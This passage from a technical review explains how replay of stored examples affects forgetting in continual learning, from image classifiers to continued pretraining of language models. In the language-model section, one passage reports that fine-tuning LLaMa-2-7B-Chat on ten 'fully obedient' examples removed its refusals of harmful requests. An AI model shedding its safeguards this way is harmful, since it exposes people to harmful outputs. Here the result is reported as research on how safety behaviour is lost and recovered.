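The appendix has a more obvious error in the formula for r, where π is replaced by the sum of the two classes' retained shares. If both shares are 0.5, r becomes infinite, which implies that the classes are less separable with full replay than with half the data. The formula in the main text does not have this problem.

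The more important assumption is that π is above zero for every non-empty buffer. It fails if the network fits a stored photograph of a bicycle by memorizing the bricks behind it. The features for that photograph would then collapse to the bicycle mean while those for other bicycles stayed where they were, so π would be zero. In Ding and colleagues' model, this happens when the signal is weak and there are few examples. The theorem therefore shows that replay keeps old classes separable if it generalizes at all from the stored examples to the rest, but not that it does generalize.

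Measurements on CIFAR-100 support the general direction. Larger buffers moved the variation of old classes from outside the active space to inside it, and the separability ratio rose. How fast the ratio rises is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. It first describes r² as growing faster than linearly with buffer size for single-head networks and slower than linearly for multi-head ones, but two paragraphs later it describes the reverse for π.

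The statements about single-head networks are compatible. When π is small, r² is about π², so if π grows as the buffer size to the power 0.75, r² grows as the buffer size to the power 1.5. The statements about multi-head networks conflict, because if π grows faster than linearly, r² must grow faster still. The appendix assumes only that π rises with the buffer size and does not resolve the conflict. Theorem 3 holds in either case, but the paper does not reliably show which kind of network makes better use of additional stored examples.

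### Why the output layer still misreads the features

Replay trains the output layer on stored examples whose features have collapsed to a few points, and many boundaries separate those points perfectly. The features of unseen examples from the same classes are more spread out, so most of these boundaries misclassify some of those examples.

To see how this happens in two dimensions, suppose the stored features of two old classes have collapsed to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the output layer chooses a class by the sign of x₁ + b·x₂. Both stored points have x₂ = 0, so b does not affect the loss on them. The unseen features lie at (1 + t, t) for one class and (−1 + t, t) for the other, with t spread evenly between −2 and 2.

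| Output weight b | Errors on stored examples | Errors on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 37.5% |

A probe trained on all the data finds b = −1 because it can use the direction of the spread. The stored points contain no information about this direction. Their covariance, which describes how much the features vary in each direction and together, lacks directions that are present in the full data. Some of this is unavoidable in a small sample, since 25 examples can vary in at most 24 directions around their mean. Collapse then removes most of the variation the sample does have, and it is tighter for smaller buffers. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2026), the number of missing directions stays substantial until the buffer holds nearly all the old data.

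Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that the output weights can vary arbitrarily in the missing directions, but this does not fit well with their own account of neural collapse, in which the output weights align with the class means. In the example, alignment and weight decay would each give b = 0. The output layer would then no longer be arbitrary, but it would still misclassify a quarter of the unseen examples because it doesn't account for how they spread.

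A small buffer also gives the output layer a biased estimate of each old class's mean feature. The mean of the stored examples' features lies farther from the center than the mean for the whole class, because training pushes the stored examples outward, away from other classes, and moves the unseen ones less. An unseen image from an old class therefore gets a lower score for its own class than the stored images do, so random variation can more easily give another class the highest score.

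### Tests with discriminant analysis

To find out which error matters more, Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the network's output layer with linear discriminant analysis. This method needs no training beyond computing a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them. It assigns a feature vector x to the class with the smallest distance

(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

where μ_c is the class mean and Σ the shared covariance. (The paper prints "largest", evidently a slip.) Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to directions in which the features vary a lot. If Σ is the identity matrix, all directions count equally, and the rule simply chooses the nearest mean.

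They compared four versions on TinyImageNet in the class-incremental setting:

| Class means from | Covariance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All data | All data | Best |
| All data | Identity | Much lower accuracy |
| Buffer | Identity | Lower still |
| Buffer | Buffer | Below the network's own output layer |

The drop from the first version to the second confirms that the old features are useful, but that a classifier needs the right covariance to read them. The third version shows that errors in the means do additional harm. The tests do not combine buffer means with the full covariance, or full means with the buffer covariance, so they do not show how the two errors interact. They also use a substitute classifier, and the network's own output layer could fail for other reasons, such as a general bias toward new classes.

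### Class imbalance

In the tenth task of Split CIFAR-100 with a 5% buffer, the training data contain 500 images of each new class and 25 of each old one. If batches were sampled evenly from all images, each new class would appear 20 times as often as each old one. If the imbalance is strong enough, minority collapse replaces neural collapse. The features of the rare classes shrink toward the center and their output weights become nearly identical, so the output layer can no longer tell the old classes apart.

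Balanced sampling prevents this by drawing equally from all tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues used it throughout, so unequal numbers cannot explain the gap they found. But balanced sampling repeats each stored image 20 times as often as each new one. The repetition corrects how often old classes appear but adds no variety, and it probably makes the features of those few images collapse even more tightly.

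The small gap in task-incremental learning suggests that comparisons between tasks cause much of the problem. With separate heads, the network never compares the score of an old class with that of a new one, so its answer does not change if all the old scores are too low by the same amount. The same error in a network with one head leads it to label old examples as new classes.

*What Must Replay Preserve?* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the loss is this kind of error. Deng and colleagues studied methods that store the network's output scores with each example and later train the network to reproduce them. The output layer had units for all classes from the start, so the stored scores included classes the network had not yet learned. They removed or altered parts of these scores, then tested each network before and after a correction that adds a constant to all of a task's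 scores, with a separate constant for each task. The correction can change which task has the highest-scoring class, but not the ranking of classes within a task.

Removing the scores for later classes reduced accuracy a lot, but the correction recovered most of the loss. Shuffling the scores among classes reduced accuracy less, and the correction did not recover that loss. So at least with this kind of replay, a single offset per task explains most of the larger loss. Missing covariance directions cannot be the main cause of that loss, because shifting all of a task's scores up or down does not rotate a decision boundary.

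### Remedies for the output layer

Several methods correct the output layer after training on each task. One rescales the output weights of new classes to match those of old classes, and another fits a small linear correction to the new classes' scores. iCaRL does not use the output layer at test time and instead chooses the class with the nearest average feature vector, computed from stored examples. But if those examples were also used to train the hidden layers, their features have collapsed. It might help to keep a few stored examples out of the hidden layers' training and use them only to fit the output layer, although this would leave fewer examples to preserve the features.

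In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) change the loss during training instead. They study networks with one head that see each new example only once. When a new class appears, its features lie scattered among the clusters of old classes, and the usual loss pushes the old classes away from the new images. This disruption is part of the temporary drop at a task switch, and with a small buffer the network does not fully recover from it.

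Suppose a new image gets a score of 3 for an old class and 0 for each of two new classes. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the old class a probability of 91%. The gradient on an incorrect class is proportional to its probability, so most of the update goes into lowering the old class's score, even though the network had learned that class correctly.

Their method, ER-ACE, computes the loss on each batch of new data using only the classes in that batch. In the example, each new class gets 50% and the old class does not change. The loss on replayed data still includes all classes, so the network learns to tell old classes from new ones through the buffer. The table gives final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, with and without data augmentation.

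| Stored images per class | Replay | ER-ACE | Replay, augmented | ER-ACE, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.6 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 53.7 |

ER-ACE adds 14 to 16 points without augmentation but only 3 to 7 with it. Augmentation gives the stored images some of the variety they lack, so plain replay gains more from it than ER-ACE does. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks with 100 stored images per class, ER-ACE raised accuracy from 19.8% to 25.8% without extra computation.

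Separating old and new classes completely works less well. Caccia and colleagues found that SS-IL, which also removes the new classes from the loss on replayed data, had trouble learning the current task. Their results also suggest that the problems in the output layer and the features are connected. ER-ACE changes only how the loss treats the output scores, but this reduces the movement of old features because the gradient passes through the output layer before reaching the hidden layers.

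*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports a similar effect in networks with a separate head for each task. When a new task arrived, training only its head for up to five passes before training the whole network reduced forgetting in all three kinds of network, with little effect on the new task. A random head produces large errors at first, and training it alone keeps those errors from changing the hidden layers.

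Recent methods for pre-trained networks store the missing statistics, which are the mean and covariance of each old class's features. They draw artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution with these values and use them to retrain or realign the output layer. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) takes this approach from MOS, a 2025 method. The artificial vectors go straight to the output layer, so the method needs no old images. *LCA* (2026) fine-tunes the output layer using stored class distributions and adds a term that keeps the loss from changing much near each class mean. This term is meant to stop artificial examples that fall far from their own class mean, and close to another, from distorting the boundary.

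Covariance matrices also take up memory. For a vision transformer with 768 features, each class's matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, which take as much memory as eight uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels. The stored statistics are also accurate only while the features stay the same. These methods suit pre-trained features because those change little. In a network trained from scratch, the features of old classes would drift away from their stored means and covariances, and updating these statistics would require passing old examples through the current network.

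## When replaying a few examples increases forgetting

In nearly every experiment so far, a small buffer was worse than a large one but better than none. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, however, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) construct tasks for which replaying a few old examples causes more forgetting than replaying none, even though the data contain no noise and a single set of weights solves every task.

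### Training as projection

Their model is linear regression with more weights than examples. Many weight vectors then fit a task exactly, and gradient descent stops at the one nearest its starting point, as in the two-weight network. Evron and colleagues use this fact to describe sequential training as a series of projections.

A task's free directions are the directions in weight space at right angles to all its inputs. Moving the weights along a free direction changes none of the task's outputs. Let w* be weights that solve every task, and let e = w − w* be the current weight error. Training on task t until it fits removes the part of e that affects the task's outputs and leaves the rest:

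e_t = P_t e_(t−1)

Here P_t projects a vector onto the free directions of task t. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never move farther from w*. The network can still forget, because the squared error on an example x is ⟨x, e⟩², which depends on the direction of e as well as its length. After the first task, e is at right angles to all of that task's inputs, but the second projection can turn it so that it no longer is.

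Evron and colleagues prove that a second task causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the two tasks is 0° or 90°. They also show that returning to whole tasks eventually reduces forgetting. When training alternates between two tasks with suitably scaled data, the worst possible forgetting falls from 0.125 after one round to about 0.009 after ten.

A buffer replays only some of the old examples. In this model, replaying them is the same as adding them to the new task, which leaves the new task with fewer free directions.

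### How replay moves an error from one example to another

Suppose the first task has the inputs x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the second task has the single input x₃ = (0, 1, 0), and the true weights are (0, 1, 0). Training starts with all weights at zero.

| Point in training | Weights | Squared error on x₁ | Squared error on x₂ | Squared distance to true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
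| After task 1 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| After task 2, no replay | (0, 1, 1/2) | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| After task 2, replaying x₂ | (−1/4, 1, 1/4) | 1/16 | 0 | 1/8 |
| After task 2, replaying both | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, training on the second task raises the second weight from 1/2 to 1. This doesn't change the output for x₁, but it makes the output for x₂ too large. Replaying x₂ corrects that output by lowering the other two weights by 1/4 each, but lowering the first weight creates an error on x₁.

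If x₁ occurs in only one earlier task, replay still reduces the total error, from 1/12 to 1/16. If two earlier tasks contain x₁ and only the later one contains x₂, the error on x₁ counts twice, so replay raises the total from 1/12 to 1/8. With ten earlier tasks containing x₁ and only the last containing x₂, the total with replay is 5/8. Even so, replay leaves the weights closer to the true ones.

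Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' worst-case theorem generalizes this example. For any number of tasks T of at least two, in three or more dimensions, they construct a sequence of tasks and choose one old example to replay. As T grows, the average forgetting per earlier task shrinks in proportion to 1/T without replay but stays constant with it.

The paper's proof uses slightly different vectors, and replay does more harm with them than the paper states. If a is the length of the weight error just before the last task, the squared error on x₂ without replay is 3a²/28. The paper gives the squared error on x₁ with replay as 9a²/196, but the correct value is 6a²/28. Replay therefore doubles the total error for these vectors, even if x₁ occurs in only one earlier task.

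The paper compares the effect to retrieval-induced forgetting in people, in which recalling some items from a category makes the others harder to recall.

### Random examples and the angle between tasks

A worst-case theorem allows the replayed examples to be deliberately bad choices, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that replay can increase forgetting when the stored examples are random. In the random case, each task's inputs are Gaussian within a fixed set of directions, and forgetting is the expected squared error on new examples of the old task.

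In their construction, the first task leaves only one direction free, and the second has data along only one direction. Let θ be the angle between the first task's free direction and the closest free direction of the second task. After the first task, the weight error has some length a. The second projection shortens it to a·cos θ and tilts it by θ, which gives

forgetting = a² cos²θ sin²θ

Forgetting is largest when the angle θ is 45°. Replay removes free directions from the second task, so θ can only increase. If θ is small, replay moves it toward 45° and forgetting usually rises. If θ is already above 45°, forgetting falls.

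According to the theorem, for any true weights, in a high enough dimension d, there are two tasks for which replaying m random old examples increases forgetting on average, provided m is less than about d/15 and not too small. When d is 1,000, the inequalities in the proof hold for any m from 10 to 66.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove a three-dimensional version. In that version, replaying one random example multiplies the expected forgetting by 1/(2 sin θ). This factor comes from a direct calculation that is not in the paper. In the table, a = 1.

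| θ | Forgetting without replay | With one random example |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| 20° | 0.103 | 0.151 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.177 |
| 60° | 0.188 | 0.108 |

Replaying one example increases forgetting at angles below 30° and reduces it at larger angles. Replaying a second example removes the last free direction, and the network then solves both tasks. The relative increase in forgetting is greatest at small angles, where the network would have forgotten little without replay.

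Mahdaviyeh and colleagues show that replaying any number of examples cannot increase forgetting, averaged over random true weights, if the smallest principal angle between the two tasks' free directions is at least 45°. Replay also cannot cause forgetting if the network would forget nothing without it, because the final weights would already fit every stored example.

As stated, the 45° condition is very restrictive. If two tasks together have fewer independent examples than there are weights, some directions are free for both tasks, and the smallest angle is zero. The same proof also works with the smallest nonzero angle, because stored examples are at right angles to every direction that is free for the old task, so replaying them does not affect the directions free for both.

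### Tests with neural networks

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a linear model and a network with one hidden layer on tasks of this kind, in 3 and in 50 dimensions. In both models, forgetting rose and then fell as they replayed more examples. In three dimensions, the angle was 11.5°, for which the formula above predicts 2.5 times as much forgetting with one replayed example as with none. In 50 dimensions, replaying 50 examples eliminated forgetting when they solved the linear equations exactly.

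They then tested classification. A network with two hidden layers learned to recognize ordinary digits, then rotated ones, with or without a single replayed image. With a rotation of 45°, accuracy on the first task fell by roughly 35 to 38 points whichever digit they replayed. Replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%. Replaying a 5 made almost no difference on average over 80 runs, but in many of those runs the network forgot more with replay than without it.

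The clearest harm occurred on Split MNIST. The authors compared two sequences that used the same four digits:

| First task | Second task | Effect of replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 or 7 | Less forgetting with any number of stored images |
| 0 or 6 | 1 or 7 | More forgetting at first, less from about four images |

In the second sequence, the increase in forgetting with two stored images was statistically significant. Average forgetting was below 8 points in all these tests, so replay again did harm where there was little forgetting to prevent. The test compared only the scores for the first task's two digits, so the network could not lose accuracy by mistaking an old digit for a new one. The paper suggests that the boundary between 0 and 6 is sensitive to the choice of stored images because the two digits look alike.

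The weighting may have contributed to the harm. Replayed images had the same total weight as the new batch, so one or two replayed images accounted for half the loss. The experiments did not test whether a smaller weight would have avoided the problem.

### Tiny buffers and overfitting

Earlier results on standard benchmarks were more favorable. In 2019, Chaudhry and colleagues found that replaying a single stored example per class raised average accuracy by 9 to 17 points on four datasets, compared with sequential training. Memorizing these examples did no harm, they suggested, because the new task's data act as a regularizer, keeping the network from fitting the stored examples in a way that fails on other examples.

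In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) argued that new data can also have the opposite effect. They measured the loss along the straight line from the weights after the first task to those after later tasks with replay. The first task's test loss rose steadily along this line, while the loss on its stored examples ended at zero. No barrier of high loss separated the two sets of weights, which suggests that replay keeps the network in or at the edge of the region that suits the old task. Networks trained with different random buffers also ended up in the same region.

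The problem arises at the edge of that region. Training on the new task moves the weights away until the gradient of the loss on the stored examples starts to oppose the movement. A few examples constrain fewer directions than the whole task does, so by then the loss on the rest of the old task has already risen. This is much like the linear model, in which the weights can move freely in any direction that neither the stored nor the new examples constrain.

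Verwimp and colleagues added a few training steps on the buffer alone after each task to move the weights back from the edge. The table shows final average accuracy (%) over five tasks.

| Data | Stored images in total | Replay | Replay with extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 100 | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| Split MNIST | 1,000 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
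| Split MiniImagenet | 100 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| Split MiniImagenet | 1,000 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

The smallest buffers gained the most, and ten or twenty extra steps were enough for them. Many more steps would probably do harm, because prolonged training on only ten stored images ruined accuracy in Chaudhry and colleagues' rotated-digit test.

### When more replay always helps

Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, also analyze linear regression but find that replay helps steadily if the tasks share a solution. Their model has p weights, n random examples per task and m stored examples. If both tasks' true weight vectors have length 1 and D is the squared distance between them, learning the second task changes the expected error on the first by

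(n/p)·[1 + m/(p − n − m − 1)]·D − [n/(p − m)]·(1 − n/p)

The table gives this change for 200 weights and 50 examples per task. A negative value means the second task improves performance on the first.

| Stored examples | Same true weights | True weights 60° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.188 | 0.063 |
| 10 | −0.197 | 0.071 |
| 25 | −0.214 | 0.086 |
| 50 | −0.250 | 0.126 |

The first column seems to contradict Mahdaviyeh and colleagues because the two papers measure error differently. Banayeeanzade and colleagues test on inputs that vary equally in every direction, so the expected error is the squared length of e. Extra stored examples remove free directions and can only shorten e, whatever the data. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues count only errors on the old task's inputs. In the three-dimensional example, replaying x₂ halved the squared length of e but created an error on x₁.

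Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so it is more realistic to measure error on the old task's own inputs. But the harmful examples require tasks at particular angles to each other, which is unlikely with random inputs. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* instead assumes that each task's data are a nonlinear transformation of earlier data, and proves bounds on estimation error for several forms of replay.

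The second column shows a different kind of harm. When the tasks have different true weights, the model has to fit old and new examples that follow conflicting rules. With few spare weights, fitting both requires large weight changes that cause errors on other inputs. In this example, even the first few stored examples increase forgetting if the true weights are more than about 44° apart.

Continuing from the old weights can be better than starting again because the old weights still contain information from examples that are no longer in the buffer. With the same true weights and ten stored examples, the formula gives a change of −0.197 when training continues from the old weights, but only −0.050 when it starts from zero.

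Both terms in the formula shrink as the model grows, so larger models forget less and gain less from replay. Banayeeanzade and colleagues saw similar trends in deep networks. They then divided a fixed memory budget between stored images and extra network weights. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 56.6% with almost the whole budget used for images, 71.9% with 60%, and 63.8% with none. On three other datasets, the best share for images was 40%.

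### The cost to the new task

Old examples also compete with new ones for influence over the weights. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) concludes that a larger buffer can make a network worse at learning new tasks. It also concludes that enlarging the buffer can eventually increase forgetting, even if the tasks are similar and the data contain little noise.

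The formulas of He and colleagues do not reliably support these conclusions. They appear to treat stored examples as fresh examples of the newest task, and to include a buffer during the first task, when there are no earlier examples to store. Rederiving the two-task case without noise gives the formula of Banayeeanzade and colleagues. Under that formula, if the tasks share a solution, forgetting falls with every example added to the buffer. With 200 weights and 80 examples per task, the error on the old task changes by −0.27 with a buffer of 20 examples and by −0.40 with a buffer of 80. The formula of He and colleagues gives −0.25 and −0.16, which wrongly suggests that the larger buffer is worse.

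Even after the correction, replay still impairs learning of the new task when the tasks differ. In the 200-weight example, when the two tasks' true weights are 60° apart, the error on the new task rises from 0.75 without a buffer to 0.88 with 50 stored examples. When both tasks have the same true weights, the error falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

He and colleagues' experiments with deep networks also show this cost. They divided Tiny-ImageNet into 20 tasks and measured the error on new tasks:

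| Buffer size | After 3 tasks | After 12 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 1.18 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.09 | 1.27 |

A 5% buffer adds little to the error, while a 50% buffer raises it by 22% to 29% at these three points. If the network used a single head, part of this increase is unavoidable, because a network that has forgotten the old classes rarely mistakes new images for them, and so forgetting lowers its error on the new task.

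On CIFAR-100, He and colleagues increased the buffer from 2,000 to 10,000 images for seven existing methods. Accuracy on the current task fell by 1.5 to 12.7 points for five of them and rose for the other two. The change in accuracy therefore depends on the method as well as the buffer size.

### Choosing what to store

In the three-dimensional example, storing x₁ alone has no effect, storing x₂ alone creates a new error, and storing both solves the problem. The value of an example therefore depends on what else is in the buffer, and a method that scores each example separately cannot account for this.

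MIR, a method that Verwimp and colleagues discuss, replays the stored examples whose loss would rise most after the next update. In the three-dimensional example, it would choose x₂ first. The loss on x₁ would then rise, and MIR would replay x₁ next if it were in the buffer. The harm persists only if x₁ is missing from the buffer, so what to store matters more here than what to replay.

For very small buffers, a good first step is to store examples from every class. Chaudhry and colleagues compared reservoir sampling with three methods that store the same number of examples from each class. The table gives average accuracy on Split CIFAR, in percent.

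| How to fill the buffer | 1 example per class | 13 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 53.1 | 68.5 |
| Most recent examples | 56.2 | 64.3 |
| Closest to the class's average features | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Closest to the centers of several clusters | 56.6 | 65.2 |

When the memory has an average of one slot per class, reservoir sampling often removes every example of some classes. This rarely happens with more slots, and storing a random sample then works better than storing the most typical examples. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to equal shares of memory for each class when a class is down to its last stored example.

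The choice of replay examples also affects how well the model learns the new task. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that increasing the buffer from 0% to 50% raised the new-task error from 0.196 to 0.382 with random sampling, but only from 0.195 to 0.218 with herding, which picks examples whose average features match those of their class. They do not report how much each method forgot in this comparison. Typical examples may interfere less with new learning because their gradients are small. If so, they may also protect the old task less, as in the argument for mid-angle sampling.

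These results don't establish a universal minimum buffer size. In the linear model, replay can't increase forgetting once the stored examples span the old task's inputs, but that can take as many examples as there are input dimensions. On Split MNIST, about four images were enough for replay to help. An engineer with a very small buffer can check for harm by training once with replay and once without, then comparing accuracy on old-task examples that were never in the buffer.

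Changing when replay happens may help if the tasks conflict. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compares training on a mix of old and new examples to training on the new task first and replaying the old examples afterward. According to He and colleagues' summary, replaying afterward works better when the tasks differ substantially.

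## Replay in language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers often train the model further, either on a small dataset for one purpose (fine-tuning) or on billions of tokens in a new language or field (continued pretraining). Pretraining is then the earlier task. The pretraining text is usually far larger than later training can use, so in many experiments researchers replay fresh samples from it instead of repeating a small buffer.

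The usual measure of forgetting is the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text. A rise of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than before.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) reports that mixing a small percentage of old text into the new training data reduces forgetting during continued pretraining. Later work measured how small that percentage can be.

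### What one percent of old text does

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters (weights) on 12 kinds of text. They used 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text and replay shares of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured each model at the point where its loss on unseen new text was lowest. The rise in pretraining loss closely followed

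rise = C·D^b / [(1 + Kλ)·P]^a + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, P the number of parameters and λ the replay share. The other five letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as a larger model. For mathematics problems, K is about 9,100, so a 1% share reduces forgetting as much as a model 92 times the size would.

The table gives the first term of the formula for 30 million fine-tuning tokens, calculated from the published constants.

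| Fine-tuning text | 41M, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Computer code | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

The constant E adds another 0.05 or 0.06 in every case, and replay does not reduce it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one loses some of the benefit of that low rate, even if all the data come from pretraining.

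The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss. For a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, so the last column of the table shows only that the first term is close to zero.

In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens when it reached its best point. Bethune and colleagues also limited how much old text the smallest model could draw on. A small pool was enough for short fine-tuning, but in longer runs the model saw the same old tokens many times and overfitted to them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose. Small image buffers have the same problem.

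### Longer training on new languages and fields

A 1% replay share is less likely to be enough when there is as much new data as old. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. They compared no replay with shares of 25% and 50%, so the experiment does not show whether a share below 25% would have been enough.

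They also tested Meta-Experience Replay, the method meant to align the gradients of old and new examples. Their version uses an update called Reptile, which after every 500 batches undoes nine-tenths of the change those batches made to the weights. The table shows the English loss at the end of the sequence and, in parentheses, its rise since the end of the English stage, calculated from their results.

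| Parameters | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay | 25% replay with Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99M | 4.70 (+1.10) | 4.03 (+0.83) | 3.60 (+0.60) | 3.98 (+0.88) |
| 560M | 4.20 (+0.90) | 3.53 (+0.63) | 3.12 (+0.57) | 3.38 (+0.68) |
| 1B | 3.70 (+0.70) | 2.78 (+0.28) | 2.50 (+0.20) | 2.62 (+0.07) |
| 6B | 2.00 (+0.10) | 1.30 (+0.10) | 1.17 (+0.07) | 1.11 (+0.16) |

Replay clearly reduced forgetting in the three smaller models. In the largest, the English loss rose by about 0.1 with or without replay. Its final loss was much lower with replay, mainly because it was already lower after the English stage (1.20 with a 25% replay share, 1.90 without replay). At that stage the buffer contained only English, so replay amounted to extra training on English text. A 25% replay share needs 1.33 times as much computation per new token, and a 50% share needs twice as much.

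Reptile lowered the final English loss at every model size, but with 25% replay it reduced the rise in that loss only in the 1B model. Abbes and colleagues did not measure the inner products of gradients, so it is unclear whether Reptile aligned the gradients. It may help simply because pulling the weights back so far limits how far they move. Reptile adds almost no computation. On three English benchmarks, the 6B model averaged 69.3% without replay, 75.5% with 25% replay, and 76.8% with both 25% replay and Reptile. A model trained on all three languages together averaged 76.0%.

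Abbes and colleagues conclude that a 25% replay share is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that raising the share from 25% to 50% is not.

Forgetting can remain substantial when replay makes up 10% of the training data. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text. With replay fixed at 10%, the loss on general text rose by 0.125 and scores on general tasks fell by 6.7 points. With their own method, the model learned the legal text equally well, but the loss on general text rose by 0.071 and scores on general tasks fell by 4.9 points.

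At each step, the method scores a set of old and new examples and trains on the half with the highest scores. An old example's score is the rise in its loss since pretraining. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a reference model already trained on the new data. All old examples start with a score of zero, so replay begins only after some forgetting has occurred, as in the feedback loop behind the stability gap.

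On German text, this produced an average replay share of 24%, with replay concentrated on the kinds of knowledge that the model forgot most without it. Fixed shares of 17% and 32% reduced forgetting for every kind of knowledge, but the most vulnerable kinds were still forgotten most. The method requires an additional reference model and an extra pass over the candidates at every step. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a similar idea based on spaced repetition in human learning, with a separate review schedule for each old example.

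### What fine-tuning hides and what it erases

A rise in loss can mean that the model has lost the old knowledge or only that it has stopped using it. To distinguish between the two, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it, without replay, on questions about 20,000 new people.

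Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of the new task. To measure how much knowledge remained, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model from various points on questions about half of the old people, then tested them on questions about the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps, and to 96% even for the model from the end of the new task. So the new task had made about 4% of the old answers unrecoverable by this test and had only suppressed most of the rest.

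A language model can recover lost behavior with very little data. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusal examples, repeated ten times, raised the score to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues also tracked the main direction in which the hidden features vary. During training without replay, it shifted in the first steps of the new task and later shifted back, leaving almost no net change. Accuracy on the old questions still ended at 11%, so this measure does not capture whatever kept the old answers from returning. For training with replay, they report the path of the loss instead of these feature measurements. A model that also trained on 20% of the old data first moved away from the solution to the old task and then returned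 toward it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so much knowledge can disappear and return. They pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of fictional people, with the answers for each group drawn from a separate list, such as a different set of cities. They then fine-tuned it on facts about new people whose answers all came from the second list. Without further training on the first group, the model's recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

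The reason for the collapse is that questions about different people are phrased alike, so their internal representations have a large part in common. Let c be the size of this common part, from 0 to 1. An update for one new fact then also moves every old fact's hidden state, approximately at the rate

−c · (average error gradient of the new facts)

At first, training on each new fact pushes the model the same way, toward answers on the second list. The hidden states for the old facts therefore all move in one direction, which hides the right answers but hardly changes the differences between the facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shift also makes the new facts harder to tell apart, because the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Training then reverses the shift, but changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

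Subtracting the common shift from the network's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, after fine-tuning it on new facts. The model recovered by itself when the new answers were random, but not when they followed a pattern, as when a car's name hints at its maker. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts.

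### Why a small share can be enough

One explanation is that pretrained features need little replay to stay stable. The retraining tests support this, since most of the old knowledge survived without replay. If the main damage is a shift shared by all the old facts, a few replayed examples can help correct it for all of them.

The shift equation makes this more precise, although Palit and colleagues did not test replay. With a replay share λ, the average error gradient becomes

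(1 − λ) · (new facts' average) + λ · (old facts' average)

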